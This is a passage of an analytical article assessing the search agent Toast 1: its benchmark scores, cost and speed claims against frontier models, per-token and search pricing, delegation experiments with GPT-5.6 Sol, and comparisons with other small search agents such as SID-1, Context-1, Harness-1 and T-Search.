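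Qwen's scores are some evidence that Toast 1's results come partly from its training, and not only from a good engine and harness. Qwen had both, and it is probably a larger model than the one Mixedbread started from, though of the same family. At its best settings, Qwen scores 0.670 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a single run of Toast 1 scores 0.805, and 0.434 on OfficeQA Pro, where Toast 1 scores 0.491. On LongSeal, Qwen is slightly ahead, 0.691 to 0.682. The training therefore seems to have helped most when an agent has to gather several pieces of evidence, and little or not at all when it has to tell one good document from fifty plausible ones.

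## Is it ten times cheaper and twelve times faster?

At similar quality, Toast 1 is more than ten times cheaper than Claude Opus 5 and can be more than twelve times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't reach both figures against the same model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Sol costs about eight times as much as a single run of Toast 1 and takes about ten times as long, while Opus 5 costs thirteen times as much and takes five times as long. Some small general-purpose models are cheaper than Toast 1 and find about as much in certain collections, but they are far slower.

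### Matching the scores first

With its reasoning off, DeepSeek costs $0.017 per question on BrowseComp-Plus, less than half of Toast 1's $0.044. But it misses more of the evidence, scoring 0.474 against Toast 1's 0.805.

Comparing Toast 1 with Sol at high effort makes the opposite mistake and favors Toast 1. Sol costs 9.8 times as much as a single run of Toast 1 on that test and takes 20 times as long, which seems to confirm the headline. But Sol also scores 0.863 at that setting, so part of the extra money and time goes toward better results.

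The ratios below come from the costs and median latencies that Mixedbread published with the announcement. All but the last compare systems with similar scores:

| Test | Toast 1 | Frontier model | Times cheaper | Times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Default, 0.805 | Sol, low, 0.812 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Default, 0.805 | Opus 5, high, 0.789 | 13.0 | 4.9 |
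| BrowseComp-Plus | Fused, 0.857 | Sol, high, 0.863 | 4.4 | 15.9 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Default, 0.491 | Opus 5, high, 0.492 | 15.1 | 5.3 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Fused, 0.531 | Sol, low, 0.547 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| LongSeal | Fused, 0.708 | Sol, low, 0.617 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A company that asks 10,000 questions a month like those in BrowseComp-Plus would pay $442 for single runs of Toast 1 and $3,657 for Sol at low effort. Toast 1 would typically take 8 seconds to answer each question, compared with 83 seconds for Sol.

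The cost claim holds up best against Opus 5, which is expensive but fairly quick, and the speed claim holds up best against Sol, which is cheaper but slow.

The fused configuration has a much smaller price advantage because its price covers three runs. Prime Intellect compares each system at its best-scoring setting, averaged over the three tests, and finds Toast 1 about 3.5 times cheaper than the next competitor on the chart. That is half the lowest figure in Mixedbread's range of 7 to 11. Fusion adds little time, so Toast 1 keeps its lead in speed.

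LongSeal has no close match, so the table uses Sol's best setting there. Sol answers these questions so quickly that Toast 1 can hardly be much faster. With reasoning off, Sol finishes a tenth of a second sooner than a single run of Toast 1, but it scores only 0.549. Opus 5 scores highest on this test, but even its cheapest setting, low effort, costs 3.9 times as much as the fused configuration and takes 1.9 times as long.

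### The Pareto frontier and the cheap models

Mixedbread says Toast 1 establishes a new Pareto frontier for both cost and speed. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. A buyer who cares only about those two measures has no reason to choose a system that is off the frontier.

OfficeQA Pro gives a different frontier for cost than for speed:

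| System | nDCG@10 | Cost | Median latency | On the cost frontier | On the speed frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 0.498 | $0.019 | 144 s | yes | no |
| Toast 1, default | 0.491 | $0.035 | 8 s | no | yes |
| Toast 1, fused | 0.531 | $0.079 | 10 s | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 0.541 | $0.135 | 97 s | yes | no |
| Sol, high | 0.573 | $0.422 | 120 s | yes | yes |
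| Opus 5, high | 0.492 | $0.535 | 42 s | no | no |

Luna costs about half as much as a single run of Toast 1 and scores slightly higher, though the difference in score could easily be chance. A developer could also run Luna three times and merge the rankings for about $0.056, less than the fused configuration costs. Mixedbread didn't test this, so nobody knows whether Luna would gain as much from fusion as Toast 1 does.

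The result is similar on LongSeal, where DeepSeek at maximum effort scores 0.680 for $0.0075 per question and a single run of Toast 1 scores 0.682 for $0.0237. Toast 1 costs about three times as much and stays on the cost frontier only because it scores 0.002 points higher. But it takes 6.6 seconds, compared with 118 for DeepSeek.

On BrowseComp-Plus, no cheap model does as well. Luna's best score there is 0.734, for $0.017. GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort seems to come close, scoring 0.782 for $0.049, but that cost looks too low. Terra costs $0.121 at medium effort on the same test and $0.125 at low effort on OfficeQA Pro. Mixedbread left out Terra's cost with reasoning off because its records showed more cached tokens than input tokens, which made the cost negative. A smaller error of the same kind could make a cost too low without making it obviously wrong.

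Both configurations of Toast 1 are on the speed frontier in all three tests, and on the cost frontier in five of the six cases.

### What Toast 1 costs per token

Providers charge separately for input, for output and for cached input, which is text that the model has already processed in an earlier request. These are the prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
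| Toast 1, launch discount | $0.30 | $0.036 | $0.72 |
| Toast 1, regular price | $0.50 | $0.06 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, when Toast 1 came out | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion from 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |

Mixedbread's *Pricing* lists a 40 per cent discount on Toast 1. The discount was still running on 1 December 2026, and Mixedbread gives no end date. The prices for Opus 5 can be worked out from Anthropic's statement of how much less Opus 5.5 costs. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists the old and new prices for the GPT-5.6 models.

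Toast 1 is much cheaper per token than Sol or Opus 5, but not cheaper than Luna. With the discount, its input costs 1.5 times as much as Luna's. At the regular price, its input costs 2.5 times as much and its output costs the same. Searching is mostly reading, so the input price matters far more than the output price.

Mixedbread also charges for searches. A thousand semantic searches by Toast 1 cost $1, or $2.50 with reranking, compared with the ordinary rates of $4 and $7.50. A thousand grep searches cost $0.10. Developers who run Toast 1 in their own harness can get the lower rates too. According to Mixedbread's *Create chat completion*, each tool call comes with a short-lived, single-use ticket, which the developer's program attaches to the matching search.

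### Costing the employment search

The cost of a run is the sum of its tokens and its searches:

cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price + search fees

Toast 1's search on retail and healthcare employment used 102,536 input tokens and 1,248 output tokens. Without caching, it would cost about $0.032 at launch prices ($0.0308 for input and $0.0009 for output) and $0.053 at regular prices. Output accounts for less than 3 per cent of the cost in both cases, although writing it took most of the time.

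The run also included two greps and eight semantic searches, counting the initial and overview searches. At Toast 1's rates, these add about $0.008. Mixedbread doesn't list a charge for reopening chunks or inspecting metadata.

Caching makes a large difference because the model receives the whole conversation again at each turn. The log doesn't show how long each turn was, but a simple example gives an idea of the saving. Suppose the three turns had about 17,000, 34,000 and 51,000 input tokens. The second turn repeats the 17,000 tokens of the first, and the third repeats the 34,000 of the second. Half of all the input is then cached:

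| Prices | Tokens, no caching | Tokens, half cached | Half cached, with searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch discount | $0.032 | $0.018 | $0.026 |
| Regular | $0.053 | $0.030 | $0.038 |

In a run of three turns, caching can't save much more than this. If the conversation only grows, the last turn contains at least a third of all the input, so at most two-thirds can come from the cache. With two-thirds cached, the tokens would cost $0.014 at launch prices. Pruning may reduce the saving, because caches normally work only up to the first change in the text.

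If Sol had used the same tokens, with half the input cached, it would have cost about $0.32 at its August prices, 18 times as much as Toast 1 at launch prices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also lists a charge of 1.25 times the input price for cache writes, which Mixedbread doesn't charge for. But Sol at low effort cost only 8.3 times as much as Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, so Toast 1 may have used considerably more tokens per question. Or Mixedbread may have calculated its costs at Toast 1's regular prices, which would lower the ratio for identical tokens to about 11.

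### Two prices for the same run

The announcement gives two different sets of costs for Toast 1:

| Configuration | In the text | In the tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | $0.016 to $0.023 | $0.024 to $0.044 |
| Fused | $0.05 to $0.07 | $0.071 to $0.099 |

The cheapest run in the tables costs slightly more than the most expensive one in the text. The launch discount may explain part of this. Mixedbread says the tables use list prices but doesn't specify whether those include the discount. If they don't, the discount would reduce the default configuration's costs to between $0.014 and $0.027, fairly close to the text. But it would reduce the fused configuration's costs to between $0.043 and $0.059, while the figures in the text go up to $0.07.

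The two sets also give different costs for fusion. In the text, three runs cost about three times as much as one. In the tables, they cost 2.24 times as much on both BrowseComp-Plus and OfficeQA Pro, and three times as much on LongSeal. A ratio below three is possible because runs that start with the same instructions and initial search can share cached input. But the identical ratio on two such different tests is odd, and suggests that Mixedbread estimated some of these costs with a formula.

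The text gives a median latency of eleven seconds for the fused configuration, but the highest figure in the tables is ten, so the text probably describes a different round of tests. The tables are the better source because they list each test separately and include the competitors' costs. They are also less favorable to Toast 1.

### The search fees are missing

Mixedbread mentions list prices and prompt caching when describing its method, but not search fees. The tables almost certainly leave out those fees, because they list Luna with reasoning off at $0.0033 per LongSeal question, and a single semantic search at the ordinary rate would cost $0.004. Even at Toast 1's lower rate, three searches would cost nearly $0.0033.

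Adding the fees only slightly changes the comparison with Sol. If both models made ten searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, Toast 1 would cost $0.054 per question and Sol at low effort would cost $0.406, or 7.5 times as much, compared with 8.3 times without the fees.

Search fees matter much more for the cheap models. On OfficeQA Pro, Luna's tokens cost $0.017 less per run than Toast 1's, but each search on Mixedbread's engine costs Luna $0.003 more. Toast 1 is therefore cheaper if both make six or more searches. The break-even point with DeepSeek on LongSeal is also six searches, and Toast 1 made eight in the employment example.

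Toast 1 may therefore be the cheapest option for Mixedbread Search customers, because Mixedbread charges them four times as much per search when they use other models. A company with its own search engine doesn't pay these search fees, so Luna and DeepSeek still cost it less than Toast 1.

### Prices have already moved

Eight days after Toast 1 came out, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20 per cent and its output price by a third, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported. The cost of a Sol search falls by between those two percentages, depending on how much the model writes. Sol now costs 5.5 to 6.6 times as much as Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus at low effort, down from 8.3 times.

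OpenAI called the new prices a promotion and at first guaranteed them until 21 November. A later price list gave 30 November as the end date. If the promotion ended on schedule, the August ratio applies again. But OpenAI has priced the newer GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, well below either price for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mixedbread's discount could end too, which would raise Toast 1's token prices by two-thirds. If the published costs use the discounted prices, Sol at low effort and full price would then cost only five times as much as Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus. If they use the regular prices, customers now save more than the tables show, because Sol costs nearly 14 times as much as Toast 1 at the discounted prices.

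Luna's price has changed the most. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced an 80 per cent cut, which took effect on 30 July, two weeks before Toast 1 came out. At the old prices, Luna at high effort would have cost $0.094 per question on OfficeQA Pro, and Toast 1 would have been 2.7 times cheaper. The price cut alone made Toast 1 the more expensive of the two.

### Why the speed advantage is sturdier

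A competitor can't remove Toast 1's speed advantage by changing its prices. The speed comes from how Mixedbread trained the model to search. Small models aren't automatically fast. Luna at high effort took longer than Sol on OfficeQA Pro. With reasoning turned off, Luna still took 22 seconds on BrowseComp-Plus and 76 on OfficeQA Pro, and its scores fell.

Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. If Opus 5 had sped up by as much, its time on BrowseComp-Plus would have fallen from 39 seconds to about 16, still twice Toast 1's time, and the cost gap would have widened.

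Mixedbread has published only median latencies, which don't show how long any model's slowest searches take. A service that usually answers in eight seconds can still frustrate users if one search in twenty takes a minute. The hosted version of Toast 1 limits this risk by allowing only three rounds.

The size of the advantage also depends on the competitor. Toast 1 is about twelve times faster than Sol on questions that need a long search, but closer to five times faster than Opus 5 at similar quality. On LongSeal, Sol is nearly as fast as Toast 1.

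Toast 1's speed matters mainly when someone is waiting for the answer. A salesperson with ten minutes before a meeting can ask it several questions, and may give up on a model that takes two minutes for each. A company that checks thousands of documents overnight would hardly notice the difference, and it could pay less by using DeepSeek or Luna with its own search engine.

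## Do frontier models answer better when Toast 1 searches for them?

GPT-5.6 Sol answers far more questions correctly with Toast 1 as its sub-agent than it did when Databricks ran it in plain Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the documents were also better prepared in the Toast 1 setup, and Mixedbread hasn't published a run that separates the two effects for this comparison. It did separate them in a second experiment, on legal work, where Sol's answers were no better with Toast 1 but Sol used about half as many tokens. Both experiments used Sol as the main model, so neither shows how Claude Opus 5 would do with Toast 1.

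### Questions about two centuries of public accounts

The first experiment uses OfficeQA Pro V2, the successor to the test on Treasury Bulletins. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes 90 questions about the US government's accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024, which fill about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages. The oldest volumes have wide foldout tables and an archaic letter "s" that software easily misreads. Each question needs evidence from an average of 6.7 documents, up from about two in the original test.

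One of the easier questions is what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. The agent has to find one page, understand that "do." means "ditto", and add up only the payments from July and November. A harder question is what the average yearly increase in Medicare spending was between 1990 and 1994, calculated by linear regression. The figures are in five annual statements, and the agent must use the latest revised figure for each year instead of the one first published.

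AI agents wrote the questions. Databricks' software picked a period, a topic, a method of analysis and a number of sources, and an agent searched the accounts for material to build a question around. Other agents then tried to solve the question from scratch, and another reviewed their solutions. Databricks discarded questions that a model could answer from memory or with a web search alone, and people checked the rest.

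An answer counts only if it matches the official one exactly, so a small rounding error is marked wrong just as a wild guess is. Needl.ai's *AskNeedl on the OfficeQA Pro benchmark* (2026) reports that on the original test the company's agent scored 64.66 per cent under the exact rule, 74.44 per cent with an allowed error of 0.1 per cent, and 84.96 per cent with an allowed error of 5 per cent.

### Seventy per cent at $1.18 a question

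Mixedbread ran Sol in Codex, with Toast 1 available as a search sub-agent, at low and high reasoning effort. It took the other results from Databricks, which had tested models in two kinds of harness. One was the model maker's own, meaning Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The other was Genie, Databricks' agent for answering questions about company data. These are the main results, with the cost per correct answer added:

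| Model | Harness | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | Codex with Toast 1 | 70% | $1.18 | $1.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | Codex with Toast 1 | 61% | $0.75 | $1.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Genie | 60% | $4.26 | $7.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Genie | 58.6% | $8.17 | $13.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Genie | 53.4% | $1.67 | $3.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 45% | $38.00 | $84.44 |
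| GPT-5.6 Luna | Genie | 38.8% | $0.60 | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 33.3% | $4.68 | $14.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 15% | $0.12 | $0.80 |

Mixedbread probably read some of Databricks' numbers off a chart. Its figure of 58.6 per cent doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 90, and its cost for Fable 5 in Claude Code differs from the $37.36 that Databricks gives. These differences are too small to affect the comparison.

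With Toast 1, Sol at low effort is more accurate than every Genie configuration and costs less than all of them except Luna. Luna in plain Codex is the cheapest per correct answer, at $0.80, but it gets 85 per cent of the questions wrong. Checking which answers are right could easily cost more than running the model.

### Nine more correct answers

Sol with Toast 1 answered 63 of the 90 questions correctly, and Fable 5 in Genie answered 54. A lead of nine questions could still be luck. If the two results came from separate samples of questions, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would be:

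0.70 − 0.60 ± 1.96 · √(0.70 · 0.30 / 90 + 0.60 · 0.40 / 90) = 0.10 ± 0.14

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 4 points in Fable 5's favour to 24 points in Sol's.

Both systems answered the same 90 questions, but Mixedbread reports only the totals, and question-by-question results would better show whether Sol's nine-question lead could be chance. Given the totals, Sol could have solved all 54 questions that Fable 5 solved, plus nine more. Two equally good systems would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 256 tries. Sol could also have solved 25 questions that Fable 5 missed, while Fable 5 solved 16 that Sol missed. In that case, chance would produce a lead of at least nine about a fifth of the time.

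Errors in the official answers could also affect the comparison. Bozhinov's *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* reports that Parsewise, a document-analysis company, disputed 15 of the original test's 133 official answers after finding later bulletins with revised figures. If Databricks accepted all 15, Parsewise's score would rise from 58.65 to 69.92 per cent. At the same rate, V2 would have ten disputable answers, one more than Sol's lead. It may well have fewer, since Databricks' reviewers kept only questions whose answers they considered unambiguous.

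The rise from 33 to 70 per cent is too large to be due to chance, since the same calculation gives an interval of 23 to 50 points for it. A difference in reasoning effort can't explain it either. Databricks doesn't say which setting it used for Sol, but even at low effort, Sol with Toast 1 scored 28 points higher than Sol did in Databricks' test with plain Codex.

### What Codex had to work with

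The documents probably explain part of the rise. Databricks doesn't list the files it gave Codex, but they were almost certainly PDFs that nobody had converted to text. It describes conversion, using a tool called ai_parse, as an extra step in Genie. It also found that Fable 5 in Claude Code got stuck in loops while trying to parse many documents, which raised the cost of one question to $37. For the original test, Databricks removed the text layer that many of the PDFs contained, so agents had to do their own character recognition.

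Toast 1 searches documents that Mixedbread has already parsed and indexed, so the rise from 33 to 70 per cent combines the effects of at least three changes: readable text, a search index and a search agent.

*OfficeQA Pro* reports that giving agents parsed documents improved their scores on the original test by an average of 16.1 per cent in relative terms. The same improvement would raise Sol's 33.3 per cent to only about 39 per cent. Parsing may help more in V2, because foldouts from the 1790s are harder to read than Treasury Bulletins. Databricks' *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup* says that parsing "contributes significantly" to Genie's 24-point lead over the standard harnesses, but doesn't say how much of the lead it accounts for.

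Sol rose from 33.3 to 58.6 per cent in Genie without Toast 1, so a different harness with parsed documents was enough for about 25 of the 37 points. The remaining 11 points have nearly the same margin of error as the lead over Fable 5. Cost is the stronger argument for Toast 1 over Genie, which spent $8.17 per question with Sol, nearly seven times as much as Toast 1.

In March, Mixedbread tested Codex with Mixedbread Search alone on the original OfficeQA Pro, where the search engine added eight points. Mixedbread hasn't published the same test on V2. Anyone could now run it, because Databricks has released the questions and the parsed documents. A full comparison would take four runs of Sol in Codex at the same reasoning effort, one each with the raw PDFs, the parsed text, Mixedbread Search and Toast 1. The run with raw PDFs would cost about $420, at $4.68 per question.

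### Other scores on the same test

Databricks doesn't seem to have revised its results. Its announcement gives two averages for the standard harnesses, 37.5 and 26.0 per cent, but they cover different sets of models. The lower one includes cheap models such as Luna. *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, a post by Tushar_Parekar on Databricks' forum, repeats the 26 per cent average.

Databricks first used the questions in a live contest for 11 university teams, the Grounded Reasoning Cup. Stanford won with 57 correct answers (63.3 per cent), using Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The students had traced their agent's mistakes on the original test and written more than a hundred short sets of instructions to prevent them, such as how to find the right table.

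Sol with Toast 1 answered six more questions correctly than Stanford, but the conditions were very different. The teams received the documents 36 hours before the contest and had 15 minutes for each round of 15 questions. They could also step in while the agent was working and resubmit three answers. Stanford's result does show how much a team can achieve without a specialised search model. Among teams that used the same model, the best scored on average 30.4 points higher than the worst, which is almost as large as the gap between Sol with Toast 1 and Sol in plain Codex.

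In August, Mixedbread called its 70 per cent result a new state of the art. Parsewise has since claimed the state of the art for its own agent, Navi, in a website banner. The banner doesn't include a score, so it is unclear whether Navi beat Mixedbread's result or only those that Databricks published.

### The price of a finished answer

Toast 1 makes a finished answer cheaper, but by less than the "up to 10×" that Mixedbread advertises for search. Sol with Toast 1 costs 3.6 times less per question than Fable 5 in Genie, and four times less than Sol in plain Codex. The saving is smaller because Sol still plans, calculates and writes the answer. A single run of Toast 1 cost $0.035 on the original OfficeQA Pro, so even ten searches would account for less than a third of the $1.18 total per question. Cutting its price further would save little compared with what Toast 1 already saves by reducing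 how much Sol reads.

The comparison with plain Codex also depends on how often a company uses the same documents. Databricks leaves the one-time cost of parsing out of Genie's figures, and Mixedbread's per-run figures presumably leave out parsing and indexing too. Codex extracts the text during each run, so its $4.68 includes that cost. A company that asks thousands of questions about one archive can ignore the initial cost, but it could be most of the total for a lawyer who needs only three answers from a set of documents.

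Mixedbread says Toast 1 sets a new standard for speed per task as well as cost, but it didn't publish how long finished answers took in either experiment.

### An invented law firm

The second experiment uses a test from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes a fictional law firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 46 clients and 266 matters (individual cases and deals). The firm's 9,288 files contain 108 million tokens, far too many for an agent to read.

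Harvey first wrote a short specification for each matter, with facts such as a two-year non-compete clause or a lawsuit that ended in a settlement. Software then turned each specification into 10 to 200 realistic documents. Harvey can therefore work out the correct answers from the specifications, while an agent has to find the facts in the documents. The 250 tasks include searching for precedents and working out what a client usually prefers, and they often have no obvious keyword to search for. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria.

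Mixedbread gave 33 randomly chosen tasks to Sol in three configurations:

| Configuration | Total tokens | Turns per task | Tokens per turn | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search through the file system | 80.6 million | 21.7 | 113,000 | 55 |
| Mixedbread Search | 47.0 million | 14.6 | 98,000 | 55 |
| Toast 1 on Mixedbread Search | 23.0 million | 11.2 | 62,000 | 55 |

(The tokens per turn follow from the other columns.)

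This experiment is much better designed than the first because Mixedbread changed only the search and kept the main model, tasks and grading the same. The last two rows also use the same search engine, so the drop from 47 to 23 million tokens shows the effect of adding Toast 1. The engine accounts for 58 per cent of the total saving and Toast 1 for 42 per cent. Comparing only the first and last rows would make Toast 1's saving look more than twice as large as it is.

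Sol took 23 per cent fewer turns with Toast 1 than with Mixedbread Search alone, and used 36 per cent fewer tokens per turn. One would expect fewer tokens per turn if Sol no longer has to keep the results of every failed search in its context for the rest of the conversation.

### Whose tokens are in the total?

Mixedbread doesn't specify whether the 23 million tokens include Toast 1's own. If they don't, the total could be much higher. The employment search used almost 104,000 tokens, so one such search for each of the 33 tasks would add 3.4 million. Seven searches per task would bring the total back to 47 million, and Toast 1 would have taken over reading from the other model without reducing the overall amount.

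Mixedbread probably counted only Sol's tokens in the 23 million. It says that costs fell by "over 60%" compared with the file-system search, while tokens fell by 71 per cent. If the 23 million included many of Toast 1's cheap tokens, costs should have fallen by more than tokens did. This evidence is weak, though, because caching saves more in longer conversations, which would also make costs fall by less than tokens.

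Customers would save money either way. If Sol's tokens cost an average of $1 per million after caching, a task would cost $2.44 with the file-system search. With Toast 1, it would cost $0.83, including $0.70 for Sol and $0.13 for searches, assuming five searches per task at $0.026 each. That 66 per cent reduction is in line with Mixedbread's figure, even though the searches would add 17 million tokens.

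### What an equal score can show

The 33 tasks are weak evidence for Mixedbread's conclusion that Toast 1 "preserved answer quality". The score is probably the average percentage of criteria that Sol's answers met, since Pereyra and Grupen found that Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each met about half. If the difference between two configurations has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the margin of error for the average difference is 2 × 30 / √33, or about 10 points. Toast 1 could make the answers noticeably worse or better and still score 55 in a sample this small. Using all 250 tasks would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

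The equal score is also a little disappointing for Toast 1. Pereyra and Grupen attribute most failures on this test to models stopping their search before they had found everything. The models usually reasoned correctly about what they did find. A search specialist should therefore have its best chance of improving answers here. Either Toast 1 found little that Sol would have missed, or Sol didn't use what Toast 1 found, or the sample was too small to show an improvement.

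### What the main model never sees

Suppose the salesperson asks Sol whether the customer is likely to renew, and Sol hands the search to Toast 1. Toast 1 returns the meeting notes and the unpaid invoices but misses the Slack thread about the promised repair. Sol may conclude that the customer is short of money, when the customer is actually withholding payment until the repair is done. Sol can request more evidence but has no particular reason to. If Sol had done the search itself, it would also have read passages that Toast 1 saw and left out, and one of them might have mentioned the repair.

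Toast 1 returns the original text of its chunks, so Sol won't be misled by a summary, but it can still miss information that Toast 1 leaves out. In the Medicare question, a sub-agent might return five pages with the figures as first published. Sol could then run the regression correctly and still get the wrong answer.

This is a concern with financial archives, because Toast 1 was worse than Sol at finding the right pages in the original OfficeQA Pro. Sol's 70 per cent on V2 suggests that it can still answer well with a weaker searcher, perhaps by asking follow-up questions. But Mixedbread doesn't report how often Sol called Toast 1, or whether Sol also opened documents itself.

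Mixedbread hasn't published a direct test, which would check whether Toast 1 had returned the necessary evidence for the questions that Sol got wrong. The closest evidence is Pereyra and Grupen's finding that as tasks required more separate points, the share of answers that met every criterion fell to zero for both models they tested. Complete answers are hard even for an agent that finds most items. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding each item, independently of the others, it has a 35 per cent chance of finding all of ten items and a 12 per cent chance of finding all of twenty.

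Sol and Opus 4.8 did their own searching in those runs, so delegation didn't cause the problem. Delegation could make it worse, because a smaller model decides when a search is complete, and Mixedbread's hosted version has only two rounds of searching after the initial one. It could also help if the sub-agent's lower cost allows more searches. The equal scores in Mixedbread's legal experiment don't show which effect is larger.

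The teams in the Grounded Reasoning Cup found ways to limit similar errors. Stanford's agent returned to the original PDFs when the parsed text lacked context, and a second agent extracted the figures again and checked the calculations. The team switched off the second agent halfway through the contest to save time, then turned it back on in the final round, where it corrected the answer that secured the win. In part of Yale's system, the same model collected the evidence in one step, then checked the cited sources and calculated the answer in another.

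Developers who use Toast 1 can do something similar by letting the main model open source documents and run a few searches of its own. The model will catch a misread figure by rereading the cited pages, but it needs to run a new search to have a chance of finding the Slack thread.

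## How does Toast 1 stand against other search agents and newer models?

Toast 1 is one of several small models that companies and universities have trained to search nearly as well as frontier models. How it ranks among them is unknown because the published tests don't overlap. The most detailed reports on rival agents appeared before August, too early to include Toast 1, and Mixedbread compared it only with general-purpose models. Mixedbread's announcement mentions two rivals, SID-1 and Context-1, in a footnote.

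The rivals' reports still help in judging Toast 1, because they include experiments that Mixedbread hasn't published for its own agent.

### SID-1 and the case for small searchers

*The new agentic search models* (2026), a post by the search consultant softwaredoug, says that general-purpose models learned to search mostly on the web, with tools that work almost flawlessly. A company's own search engine is usually much weaker, and its users often use words in specific ways. For example, furniture shop customers who type "bistro tables" want small outdoor tables, but a general-purpose model may look for restaurant equipment. A small model can learn to work with such a search engine and costs less to run.

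The post credits a startup called SID with the first of these models, SID-1. Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RAG stack has about a year left* summarises SID's technical report. SID trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on SID's own questions about finance, science, law, email and general knowledge. SID-1 found 84 per cent of the relevant documents, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 45 per cent for an ordinary search with a reranker.

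SID-1 works much like Toast 1. *Training SID-1 to beat GPT-5 at search with 1k+ QPS RL* (Rumpf and Dauncey, 2026) describes how SID gave the model 16 attempts at each training question and scored each attempt on whether it found the right documents, ranked them well and finished quickly. During training, the model went from about five searches per question to about 20, but still took only three or four turns because it learned to run searches in parallel.

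Each turn takes 0.8 to 1.4 seconds of writing and about 0.1 seconds of searching. Twenty searches would take 18 to 30 seconds if run one per turn, but only 3.6 to 6 seconds if run five per turn. Rumpf and Dauncey report 5.5 seconds per question for SID-1 and 131 for GPT-5.1 at high effort. Toast 1's median of eight seconds is similar to SID-1's time, so it is much faster than a frontier model but not unusually fast for a search agent.

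Bonsai's *Agent search with SID* describes an outside trial of SID-1. For the query "novels inspired by early cultures", the model wrote four searches, then two more, and ranked the results in its third turn. Bonsai reports that the model was easy to add to an existing search application.

### What to do with text the agent has already read

Long searches fill an agent's context with passages that turn out to be irrelevant, and Toast 1 deletes them. Chroma (2026), a search database company, had already used this method in Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter agent released in March. Context-1's context window holds 32,768 tokens, a quarter of Toast 1's. After every turn, the harness shows the agent how many tokens it has used. Beyond a certain point, the harness refuses every call except a deletion.

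Chroma built Context-1 from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Training raised the share of deletions that were correct from 82.4 to 94.1 per cent. Across Chroma's tests, the share of relevant documents in the final list rose from 36.1 to 64.1 per cent.

Context-1 can still leave out a document it has found. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reran it on eight benchmarks. On LongSeal, Context-1 found the right document for 85.8 per cent of questions but returned it for only 56.3 per cent.

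Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Context-1, built a new agent from the same OpenAI model and moved most of the record-keeping out of the model's context. The harness for Harness-1 keeps:

- a draft list of up to 30 documents, each with an importance label
- the full text of everything the agent has found, so that the agent can reopen it
- an index of names and dates that occur in more than one document
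- a record of the claims that the agent has checked against the text

The harness also fills the draft list with the top eight results of the first successful search, so the agent edits a list instead of starting with an empty one. In the salesperson's case, the index could show that the meeting notes and a Slack thread share a project name. If the agent had dismissed the thread earlier, it could reopen the thread, whereas Toast 1 can't reopen a chunk it has deleted.

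On LongSeal, Harness-1 found the right document for 94.4 per cent of questions and returned it for 89.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with parts of the harness switched off. Removing all the extra features cut the share of relevant documents in the final list by about an eighth, from 0.584 to 0.513. Removing only the tool for reopening documents raised that share slightly, although the agent returned fewer of the documents that contained the answer. External memory as a whole seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show that Toast 1 loses much by making deletions final.

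T-Search, from the Russian company T-Tech, drops everything the agent has not explicitly saved. According to *T-Search*, the agent works in up to five stages, each with many turns. At the end of a stage, it saves the useful chunks with a reason for each and lists which parts of the question are covered and which are still open. The next stage starts with only the question and these notes. A new query can retrieve a chunk from an earlier stage, so the agent could still find the Slack thread after dropping it.

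This method is thorough but needs many searches. By the end of training, T-Search ran 24 to 28 searches per question, and one difficult question took 48. Mixedbread's hosted version of Toast 1 allows at most 16 calls after the initial search.

| Agent | Base model | What training rewarded | Text it no longer needs | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SID-1 | Qwen3-14B | Finding and ranking documents, speed | Reads short excerpts first | Hosted access |
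| Context-1 | gpt-oss-20b | Mostly recall, with some precision | Agent deletes it | Open |
| Harness-1 | gpt-oss-20b | Mostly recall, plus varied use of tools | Harness stores it outside the context | Promised |
| T-Search | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recall alone | Agent drops it unless saved | Open |
| Toast 1 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recall, nDCG, a judge's view of the list and the search | Agent deletes it | Closed |

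### What to reward

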